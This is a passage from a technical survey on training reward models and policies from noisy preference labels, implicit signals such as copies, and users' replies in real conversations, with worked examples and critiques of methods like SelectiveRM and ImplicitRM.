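A third approach builds the flips into the model's prediction. The reward model still predicts that 90% of people prefer A, but training compares the labels with 74%, the share expected to favor A when 20% of labels are flipped. With enough data and the right flip rate, this also recovers the gap of 2.20. The loss on each label stays between −log 0.8 = 0.22 and −log 0.2 = 1.61. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this approach because its average loss differs from the loss on clean labels, although that difference doesn't change the best-fitting gap.

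In their main experiment, a GPT-2 model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With clean labels, DPO reached an average reward of 0.99. After they flipped 40% of the labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88, DPO with label smoothing 0.83, and corrected DPO 0.99. When they trained a reward model first and then used PPO, the ordinary loss gave 0.78, smoothing 0.87, and the correction 0.94. Smoothing therefore lowered the reward with DPO but raised it with PPO, while the correction did best with both.

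This test suits the correction because the flips follow exactly the pattern it assumes. The correction also did best on real dialogues from HH-RLHF, where, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, it raised the win rate of a Llama-2-7B policy by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

A developer with real data has to guess ε, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. But a single flip rate can't be right for every prompt. In the earlier example, the flip rate is 5% on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones, which averages 17.5% if the two are equally common. Correcting with that average gives an estimated preference of 105% on easy prompts and 75% on hard ones, when the true preference is 90% on both.

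### Leaving out labels that contradict their neighbours

Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM learns from labels on single responses, such as 1 for good and 0 for bad. It assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores, so a label that contradicts the labels of similar responses is probably wrong. It does not use a fixed flip rate for each label.

The method uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least work. Here it matches labels to the reward model's predictions. Each training step has four parts.

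1. A frozen language model converts every prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The reward model then predicts a score for each response.
2. The method calculates the cost of matching the label on response i with the prediction for response j:

   cost(i, j) = squared distance between the embeddings of i and j + loss(label i, prediction j).

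The mismatch between a label and a prediction is small only if the responses are similar and the label fits the prediction. A solver matches a share κ of the labels with predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, whereas standard optimal transport would have to match all of them. The reward model trains only on the matched labels. The solver repeats the matching at the next step, so a label it left out can return if the predictions change.

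Suppose four of five nearly identical responses are labeled 1 and the other is labeled 0, and the reward model gives each a 90% chance of being good. Using a label of 1 adds a penalty of −log 0.9 = 0.11, while using the 0 adds −log 0.1 = 2.30. Matching the 0 to a response elsewhere that the model predicts is bad would also add a large penalty, because the embeddings are far apart. If κ is 80%, the solver uses the four 1s and leaves out the 0.

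Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags. The solver chooses which labels to leave out, but the number left out depends on Cleanlab's flags, which cannot prove that a label is wrong. On SHP, this rule would discard nearly half of the data.

They tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose low Cleanlab figures they took as evidence that the original labels were reliable. They converted the ratings to 0 or 1, flipped 20% of the training labels and left the test labels alone. The reward model was a small network on top of frozen embeddings. Its mean squared error on the test labels was as follows:

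| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 15 other noise-handling methods | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

The method improves greatly on ordinary training but only slightly on the best alternative. Most of the benefit comes from leaving labels out. A version with partial matching but no embedding distances had an error of 0.065 on HelpSteer, almost as low as the full method's.

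Policies trained with SelectiveRM also gave safe replies to harmful requests more often. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 20 steps with GRPO and had another language model judge its replies. On HarmBench, 74.5% were safe with SelectiveRM and 72.7% with the ordinary reward model. On two other tests, SelectiveRM raised the share from 21.7% to 26.8% and from 65.8% to 68.4%.

The theory behind the method is weaker than its experimental results. Pan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error for the labels the solver keeps, but only argue informally that these labels are cleaner than the rest. The proof also requires a loss that is bounded and symmetric, but the cross-entropy loss in their experiments is neither.

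Pan and colleagues criticise earlier methods for ignoring instance-dependent noise, but their own experiments also leave it out. They flipped labels at random, regardless of the prompt. In some runs they flipped 1s and 0s at different rates, but this still doesn't make hard prompts noisier than easy ones. Random flips scatter wrong labels among correct neighbours, where SelectiveRM can detect them. A judge that always favours long answers would mislabel whole neighbourhoods in the same way, and the solver would keep those labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise that mimics a systematic pattern could defeat the method.

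*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested systematic label errors by flipping labels in HH-RLHF to favour shorter responses. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. The performance of the study's own method, GAPO, declined more gradually. A method that withstands random flips may therefore be a poor choice when the errors are systematic.

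### Error or disagreement

All these methods assume that each pair has a correct label, or at least a true preference rate that accidents have blurred. If 74% of labels favour A, several explanations fit equally well:

| People who truly prefer A | Flip rate | Labels for A | Correct reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 80% | 10% | 74% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 20% | 74% | 2.20 |
| 100% | 26% | 74% | no finite value |

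More labels of the same kind would not show which row is correct, because all four rows predict the same data. If the 74–26 split is genuine, correcting for 20% flips turns it into a 90–10 split, which overstates how much people agree.

Many researchers in natural language processing now treat disagreement among annotators as information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces this view through work that attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differences in values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should preserve such variation because it reflects the diversity of human values, and should choose annotators who represent the population they want to serve. Keeping every label would also keep errors, such as those from annotators who clicked at random, and the paper concedes that telling real variation from annotation errors remains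 a practical challenge.

Filtering has the opposite risk. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common ways of removing spammers, meaning annotators who answer without doing the task, by looking for unusual patterns of labels. But most spammers had label distributions similar to those of careful annotators, so the filters could end up removing people with minority opinions instead. If a filter removed half of the 26% who prefer B in the example above, the share for A would rise to 85% and the fitted gap would rise from 1.05 to 1.74. The data would look cleaner only because the filter had removed minority opinions.

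*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of filtering labels, using reward models trained on people's comparisons of simulated robot movements. One of the models tested drops labels that conflict strongly with its predictions. When the researchers flipped an extra 30% of labels on walking tasks, this model scored 59.8, against 57.0 for a more sophisticated model with no protection against noise. Without the extra flips, it scored ten points lower than the sophisticated model. On three of five robot-arm tasks, however, it scored about 2.5 points lower than a similar simple model without a filter. That difference is roughly within the variation between runs, but Yuan and colleagues report that the labels the filter flagged on those tasks were often genuinely ambiguous.

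Their own model, PrefMoE, keeps all the labels and uses four reward functions, called experts. A gating network looks at each movement and decides how much weight to give each expert:

reward = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + g₃r₃ + g₄r₄,

where the weights g add up to 1. On the walking tasks PrefMoE scored 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same model with a single expert. With 30% extra flips it kept 88% of its score, while the single-expert model kept 74%. The difference between the two was negligible with labels from 10 annotators and grew as the number rose to 100, even though the total number of comparisons stayed the same. This suggests that the extra experts help with differences between people as well as with random errors.

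PrefMoE can't represent disagreement between two people about the same pair. Its gating network receives the movement but not the annotator's identity, and the model combines the experts' outputs into one score. It can therefore learn to weigh smoothness and speed differently by situation, but not by person. A model that outputs a spread of rewards could at least record that people disagree about the pair.

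Telling error from disagreement requires information that most datasets don't keep, starting with who gave each label. HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores, but a later release added the individual ratings. How annotators work through a task may also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read each pair and found that re-reading was associated with agreement, while long, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement.

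A more direct test is to ask the same person twice. If 74% of labels favour A because of random slips at a rate of 20%, each annotator will give the same answer both times only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If the split reflects real disagreement and nobody slips, each annotator will always repeat their first answer. The test works only if people have forgotten their first answer, and it cannot identify a bias that a person applies consistently. It would also count inconsistent answers as errors when the person never had a settled preference between the two responses.

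## Learning from clicks, copies and the absence of a reaction

Preference labels can be wrong, but each one is a judgement someone gave. Logs of user behaviour, such as copying an answer, contain no label for most responses, because most users read an answer and move on. Developers who train a reward model on these logs have to decide what the missing reactions mean.

Wang and colleagues use copying as their standard example and describe it with a short equation:

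copy = satisfied × acts,

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A copy appears in the log only if the user is satisfied with the response and also acts on it. Across many users, the chance of a copy is

c = p · e,

where p, the preference, is the share of users whom the response satisfies, and e, the action propensity, is the share of satisfied users who copy it.

Suppose a response satisfies 60% of users, and 30% of the satisfied users copy it. Out of 100 users, 18 copy it, 42 are satisfied but don't copy it, and 40 are dissatisfied. The log contains 18 copies and no reaction from the other 82 users. None of those 82 is a confirmed negative, and a developer who treats them all as negatives mislabels the 42 who were satisfied.

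Propensity also varies between responses. People often paste a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a good reply in a casual conversation. If a conversational reply satisfies 80% of users and 10% of those copy it, its copy rate is 8%. If a code answer satisfies only 40% of users but half of those copy it, its copy rate is 20%, so ranking by copies places it above the reply that satisfies more users.

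Some developers still treat the absence of a reaction as a negative example in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in production, trained a separate classifier for each kind of user signal and counted every response that did not trigger the signal as a negative example. Such a classifier can predict the signal well, but treating its output as a measure of satisfaction causes problems. The project ended up using only two of these classifiers, one for whether users would continue the conversation and one for whether they would press thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples. The paper describes the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

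### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

A search engine user may ignore a relevant result at rank 10 because they never looked that far down. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) assumes that users click a result when they both examine it and find it relevant. If users examine rank 10 only 10% of the time, each click there stands for about ten relevant results, nine of which nobody examined. The method therefore multiplies each click by 1 divided by the chance of examination, which is called inverse-propensity weighting.

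Here is the same idea applied to copies, with invented numbers:

| | Code answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Responses shown | 100 | 100 |
| Responses that satisfied the user | 60 | 60 |
| Action propensity | 50% | 10% |
| Expected copies | 30 | 6 |
| Weight on each copy | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted copies | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation of the weighted count | 9 | 24 |

The weights recover the right total in both columns, but the total for conversational replies is much less certain, because it depends on only about six copies.

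A reward model also needs negative examples. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, use a loss that supplies them for recommender systems. In terms of copies, it is

copied: (1/e) · loss(good) + (1 − 1/e) · loss(bad)

not copied: loss(bad).

For the conversational replies, each of the 6 copies adds a weight of 10 to "good" and −9 to "bad", while each of the 94 blanks adds 1 to "bad". This gives the correct totals, 60 for "good" and 94 − 54 = 40 for "bad". Like the correction for flipped labels, this loss uses negative weights to undo an average error and makes training noisier.

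Both groups of researchers limit the noise by clipping, which raises any propensity below a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 20%, each conversational copy would count 5 times instead of 10. This would reduce the standard deviation from 24 to 12, but also the expected total from 60 to 30. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities, as clipping does, was tolerable, while underestimating them could be harmful.

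The method depends on knowing the propensities. Joachims and colleagues measured them on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random rank among the first 21. Since the document stayed the same, any change in its click rate came from its position. The lowest ranks got about 12% as much attention as the top one. In simulations with known relevance, a ranker that ignored this bias barely improved with more clicks, while the weighted one approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete relevance ratings.

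Saito and colleagues had no such experiment and estimated each song's propensity from its popularity. On test ratings of randomly chosen songs, their method scored 20% higher on a standard measure of the top five recommendations than an earlier method that also modelled exposure. But a song may be popular because many people saw it or because it is good, so popularity mixes exposure with quality, which the method is supposed to separate.

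### Positive and unlabelled examples

Computer scientists call the general task positive-unlabelled learning. Some examples are labelled positive, and the rest may be positive or negative. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, give the example of medical records, where a diagnosis means that the patient has the disease but may be missing only because the patient never saw a doctor.

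Most methods in this field assume that every positive example has the same chance of getting a label. If satisfied users copied 30% of responses of every type, a developer could divide each copy rate by 0.3 to get the satisfaction rate. Bekker and colleagues let this chance, called the propensity, depend on the example, as when patients with severe symptoms see a doctor more often. They prove that the weighted loss above is correct on average if the propensities are known.

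If the propensities are unknown, the problem has no unique solution without further assumptions. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that few labels can mean either that few examples are positive or that few positives get labels. One such assumption that makes the solution unique is that some identifiable group of examples is entirely positive. If developers knew of a type of answer that satisfied everyone, the rate at which users copied it would be its propensity.

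### How ImplicitRM works

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to learn preference and propensity together from the copies alone. It attaches two small neural networks, or heads, to a frozen language model. Both receive the same prompt and response, but one predicts p and the other predicts e.

The method divides interactions into four hidden groups, according to whether the user was satisfied ("positive" or "negative") and whether the user was inclined to act ("active" or "passive"). Every copy belongs to the positive-active group. A blank could belong to any of the other three, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. With an estimated preference of 0.6 and an estimated propensity of 0.3, an uncopied answer gets these values:

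| Group | Probability if there is no copy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | 0 | 0 |
| Negative-active | (1 − p) · e / (1 − p · e) | 0.12 / 0.82 = 0.15 |
| Positive-passive | p · (1 − e) / (1 − p · e) | 0.42 / 0.82 = 0.51 |
| Negative-passive | (1 − p) · (1 − e) / (1 − p · e) | 0.28 / 0.82 = 0.34 |

The two positive groups add up to 0.51, which is the preference head's training target for this answer. The naive method would use 0. The two active groups add up to 0.15, which is the propensity head's target. For a copied answer, both targets are 1.

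Write q for the preference target and a for the propensity target. The two losses are ordinary cross-entropy:

preference loss = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

propensity loss = −a · log e − (1 − a) · log(1 − e).

The size of each push during training is the difference between the target and the prediction. A blank therefore gives the preference estimate a downward push of 0.6 − 0.51 = 0.09, compared with 0.6 under the naive method. A copy gives it an upward push of 0.4.

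Training repeats the following steps:

1. Both heads make predictions for a batch of responses.
2. The formulas turn the predictions into group probabilities.
3. The method holds those probabilities fixed, so that the heads cannot reduce the loss by changing their own targets.
4. Each head takes one small step towards its targets.

Bekker and colleagues had already published an alternating method with the same formula for q. They added two safeguards that ImplicitRM lacks. They gave the propensity model only some of the input features, and they advised retraining the main model afterwards with the weighted loss when satisfied and dissatisfied cases overlap.

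### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues had no real copy logs, so they converted the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into "good" or "bad" and simulated which good responses users would copy. They left the test labels intact and measured R², the share of the variation in those labels that the reward model explains. A model that always predicts the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

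| Dataset | Naive method | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Like SelectiveRM, ImplicitRM improves on the naive method by a large margin and on the best alternative by a small one. By another measure, average absolute error, a method called SelectMix did better than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method is larger when copies are rarer. On UltraFeedback, the difference in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of good responses and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

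The researchers then trained policies with GRPO for 20 steps and had DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, judge their replies to harmful requests. The share of safe replies from Qwen2.5-7B was as follows:

| Test | Naive reward model | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.8% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| StrongReject | 90.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

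A smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher than it did with the naive reward model. The judge counts any refusal as safe, so these scores do not measure whether the policies became less useful. The link to copying is also artificial, since a real user who asks for dangerous instructions is more likely to copy them than to copy a refusal.

A more basic limitation is that the simulation, as Wang and colleagues describe it, gave every good response the same chance of a copy, because they hid a set proportion of those copies at random. The simulated users also acted on half of the bad responses, but those actions never produced a copy, so they left no trace in the data. The experiments therefore test the problem of missing negatives but not unequal propensity, which was the main reason for the method.

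A constant propensity also makes the safety results harder to interpret. With enough data, the naive reward model would learn the true preference multiplied by a constant, and GRPO removes that constant when it standardises the rewards, so ImplicitRM's advantage must come from something else, such as better learning from limited data.

In ablations, the researchers removed one part of ImplicitRM at a time. One version assumed that no blank came from a satisfied user, and another stopped the propensity head from learning. Their R² scores were 0.24 and 0.22 on HelpSteer and 0.68 and 0.65 on PKU-SafeRLHF, all clearly below the full method. The paper's text and table disagree about which scores belong to which version. Assuming that no blank comes from a satisfied user sets the preference target for every blank to 0, which makes the loss identical to the naive method's. That version should therefore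 have scored about 0.12 on HelpSteer, as the naive method did. It scored at least 0.22, so part of ImplicitRM's advantage may come from tuning or other implementation details.

### Whether copies can reveal preference

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from the true preferences. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, and these depend on p and e, which the method is meant to learn.

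The copies determine only the product of the two. Suppose 18% of users copy a certain answer. The following estimates all predict that rate:

| Preference | Propensity | Target for a blank | Average preference target, with 18% copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.18 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 1 | 1.00 |

The last column averages the target of 1 for the copies and the target in the third column for the blanks. In every row, this average equals the preference estimate that produced it, so training leaves the estimate unchanged. The fourth row is the naive method's answer. In the fifth row, everyone is satisfied and most people don't copy. Bekker and colleagues warn about this last outcome, because predicting that every example is positive brings this kind of loss to zero.

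The equations also treat preference and propensity symmetrically, so exchanging p and e turns each loss into the other. The two heads have the same architecture and receive the same input, so nothing in the training procedure makes either one represent satisfaction. If they started with identical parameters, they would stay identical and both predict 0.42 for this answer. In practice, the random starting values, the limited size of the heads and early stopping will favour some split of the 18%, but none of these contains information about what users thought.

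*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same failure in search. If every result is displayed in unique circumstances, a model can attribute all the clicks to those circumstances and rate every document as equally relevant. It then predicts clicks perfectly but ranks documents no better than chance. ImplicitRM's propensity head takes the whole prompt and response as input, so it can likewise account for all the feedback on its own.

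ImplicitRM can still beat the naive method without solving the problem. Suppose half of all responses are good, users copy half of the good ones, and the reward model separates good from bad perfectly. The naive method scores good responses at 0.5 and bad ones at 0, which gives an R² of 0.5. Two identical heads would split the copy rate of 0.5 into 0.71 × 0.71. Because 0.71 is closer to the true value of 1, R² rises to 0.83, even though the ranking of the responses hasn't changed and the model has learned nothing about propensity.

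### Information that would separate the two

The most direct solution is to ask some users. Suppose a developer asks 500 randomly chosen users whether a certain type of answer was useful, and 300 say yes. The preference is then about 60%, with a margin of error of 4 points. If 18% of users copy such answers, the propensity is 0.18/0.6 = 30%, with a range of 28% to 32%. The developer can then use this propensity to weight many more copies. This requires that the users are a random sample and that those who ignore the question are as satisfied as those who answer.

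Chang and colleagues had explicit preferences of this kind alongside their recordings of mouse and eye movements, so their model could learn how the behaviour related to the preferences. The behavioural features affected its predictions much more than response length did, although length is often among the most important features in ordinary reward models.

Randomly encouraging users to copy is less informative than asking them whether they are satisfied. Suppose a larger copy button, shown to a random half of users, raises the copy rate from 18% to 27%. The propensity to copy has risen by half, but the preference is still unknown. It could equally be 0.6, with a propensity that rose from 0.3 to 0.45, or 0.3, with a propensity that rose from 0.6 to 0.9. Random encouragement alone reveals the preference only if it makes every satisfied user copy.

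Swapping search results works under the extra assumption that a given rank gets the same attention whatever document is there. Chen and colleagues represent each rank as a point and connect two points if the same document has appeared at both ranks. They show that relevance is recoverable, up to a common multiplier, if and only if the points form one connected network. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove for a related model that similar documents at different ranks can be used in place of identical ones. Both results require attention and relevance to be explained by separate inputs, attention by rank or other circumstances and relevance by the document's content.

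A chatbot developer could make a similar separation by letting propensity depend only on circumstances such as the device and the type of task. Bekker and colleagues tested this approach on eight datasets with artificial propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, and estimated them accurately on seven. But the circumstances must also vary independently of the content. If a chatbot shows a copy button on every code answer and nowhere else, the developer cannot tell from the log whether people copy code because they like it or because the button is there.

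The log doesn't record some influences on copying, such as whether the user is writing a report or just curious. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes modelling as impossible when labels depend on unobserved variables like these.

How much this matters for training a policy depends on what propensity depends on. If it depends only on the prompt, two responses to the same prompt have the same propensity. Copy rates of 18% and 12% then mean that the first response satisfies 1.5 times as many people, whatever the propensity is. That ratio is enough to rank the responses for best-of-N selection, and GRPO's standardisation removes the shared factor, so even the naive method would work given enough copies.

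Copy rates can mislead when satisfied users copy one response to a prompt more often than another. Suppose a user asks how to sort files by size. One response gives only the command, and another also explains it. Each satisfies 60% of users, but half of the satisfied users copy the bare command and only a fifth copy from the explanation, so the copy rates are 30% and 12%. A policy trained on these rates would learn to leave out explanations, although users like both responses equally.

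### Copies from dissatisfied users

ImplicitRM assumes that every copy comes from a satisfied user, and Wang and colleagues leave misclicks for later work. Joachims and colleagues did allow for mistaken clicks. These errors don't change which ranking is best if users click the relevant results they examine more often than the irrelevant ones, and if each of these two click rates is the same across results. Joachims and colleagues' weighted method still did well in simulations where a third of clicks were on irrelevant results.

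Accidental copies are probably just as harmless if they are equally common for all responses. In the example with 18% copies, suppose 5% of the dissatisfied users copy the answer by accident. That adds 2 copies per 100 users, so a tenth of all copies are accidental.

A more serious problem is that people deliberately copy responses that later disappoint them. Programmers often copy code to find out whether it works. Code that looks right but fails may be copied as often as code that runs, and ImplicitRM would give each of those copies a target of 1. Collecting more copies would not reduce this systematic error, but using complaints from the user's next message might.

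## Learning from users' ratings and replies in real conversations

When users copy code from an answer and find that it fails, they often say so in their next message. Developers can learn more from the complaint than from the copying, because the complaint shows that the answer was bad and sometimes what a better one would have been. Chat logs contain millions of such replies, as well as ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, on a much smaller share of answers.

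### From a reply to a training example

Suppose a user asks how to sort some files and gets a command that sorts them by name. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use five categories for feedback in the next message, illustrated here with invented replies:

| Kind of feedback | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, that worked." |
| Rephrasing | "How do I put the biggest files first?" |
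| Error pointed out | "That's not right." |
| Error corrected | "No, I meant by size." |
| Request for clarification | "What does the last part of the command do?" |

Complaints and corrections are far more common than praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of messages, users retried an earlier request and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% of messages were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback.

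Detecting feedback automatically is hard. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. When it also had to separate negative feedback from positive, only 30% of its negative labels matched the annotators' labels.

Some feedback in real conversations applies only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A chatbot that learned from this reply would start giving vegan recipes to everyone. The researchers had a language model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it judged that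 48% should.

The developer can then use the feedback in several ways. The simplest is to use only whether it was positive or negative, training the policy towards answers that users praised and away from answers they criticised. Another method also uses the content of a complaint. The developer gives a language model the question, the original answer and the complaint, and asks it to rewrite the answer. The developer can then train the policy to imitate the rewrite, or can pair the rewrite with the original and mark the rewrite as better. These preference pairs can train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss or a policy with DPO.

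The training prompt usually omits the complaint, so the policy must learn to give the better answer from the original question alone. This helps if most people who ask how to sort files want them sorted by size, but if most want them sorted by name, the pair teaches the policy to give most of them the wrong answer.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip both the classification and the rewrite. They show the policy the user's next message and measure how the probability of each token in its original answer changes:

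signal for a token = log (probability with the next message / probability without it).

If a draft email starts with "Hey" and the user replies "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", the probability of "Hey" might fall from 20% to 2%. The signal is then log 0.1 = −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. If the user instead asks for the product of two numbers, the probabilities barely change, so the policy learns almost nothing.

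### What the training experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints improve training. They took conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly try out and compare chatbots. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, wrote new answers in two ways: from the user's question alone, or with the original answer and the complaint as well. The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of these answers. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer requests from WildBench. The scores with WildChat data were as follows:

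| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with the direction of the feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

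Using the user's complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores, but its WildBench scores were much lower than those from new answers to random questions. With LMSYS data, using the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score but not Mistral's, and it again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Most of the improvement over the untrained Mistral came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no feedback.

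Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Choosing questions that had drawn complaints, without using the complaints, gave no consistent benefit either. This may be partly because many of the replies the detector flagged as complaints were probably something else.

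Jin and colleagues obtained larger gains with a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve. A language model summarised each user's history as a short "persona", such as a preference for statistics and concrete evidence. The method has two versions:

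- **User-guided rewrites.** Llama rewrites an answer in response to the user's complaint, and the rewrite and the original form a preference pair. A reward model that sees the persona discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original, and a second filter removes low-quality examples.
- **User-based rewards.** For questions without feedback, Llama writes 64 answers. The reward model scores them with the persona in view, and the best and worst answers form a pair.

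Each version has a baseline that leaves out what the user revealed. The first column below shows the percentage of held-out messages for which OpenAI's o3 model predicted that the user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original. The other columns show results on standard tests that involve no particular user.

| Training | Tailored to the user | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
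| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Rewriting with the complaint raised the user-specific score by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 points for rewriting without it. On AlpacaEval, the complaint added only half a point after correcting for answer length. The uncorrected gap was 7.5 points, so longer answers probably account for most of it.

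Ten people also compared answers and preferred those from the model trained with complaints to the original Llama's 73% of the time. This comparison did not include the baseline without complaints. In a separate experiment, average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users were simulated and pointed to known errors in mathematical solutions.

### Purchases and corrections together

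Online shops record what customers buy as well as what they write. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com to train Qwen3-8B in two stages.

The first stage used about 6,300 conversations that ended in a purchase. The assistant ranked the available products, and GRPO rewarded it according to where it ranked the product the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. The second stage used about 7,400 replies in which customers criticised a suggestion, added a requirement, compared products or simply rejected what they saw. As in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, a copy of the model that could see the reply taught one that could not.

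| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Customer's issue resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Replies only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then replies | 42.1% | 60.2% |

The model learned what to recommend mainly from purchases, and how to respond to a customer's concerns mainly from replies. The two training stages complement each other, although the combined model resolved hardly any more issues than the model trained on replies alone. All tests used held-out logs rather than live customers.

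The second column depends on DeepSeek-V3.2, which both identified the feedback for training and judged whether the new answers resolved it. One published example raises doubts about that judgment. A customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day, and the original assistant offered several that would arrive the next day. The trained model recommended sets from two of the same brands and described them all as eligible for fast delivery. DeepSeek-V3.2 counted the issue as resolved, but nothing in the example confirms that the sets were eligible.

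The customer in this example never replied and bought nothing, which the study treated as a complete rejection. But the silence, like not copying an answer, could have had other causes.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' findings are more similar than their headline results suggest. In both Liu et al. and Jin et al., the largest gains on general tests came from better answers that did not use the complaints. The complaints helped most when the test accounted for what a particular user wanted.

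Liu and colleagues saw the same effect when they used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer directly. Given only the original question, the model preferred the answer that used the complaint 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. Adding the complaint to the input gave the model more information about the request, and the figures for the same answers rose to 48% and 44%.

Filtering also matters. Jin and colleagues gained roughly 20 points from complaints with their filters, but only about 3 without them. Liu and colleagues trained on all the new answers without a comparable check. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a smaller benefit from filtering. Training Qwen3-8B on conversations selected for feedback raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9, while training it on the same number of random conversations raised that score to 50.7 and slightly lowered the model's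 score on difficult mathematics and coding questions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that AI judges undervalue feedback. They took answers to hard questions, introduced one error into each, and had two models revise them with and without feedback that explained the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the correct one 81% of the time for Qwen's revisions but only 55% for Gemini's. The judge often missed errors that Gemini 3 Flash, a model of similar ability, had failed to fix without feedback.

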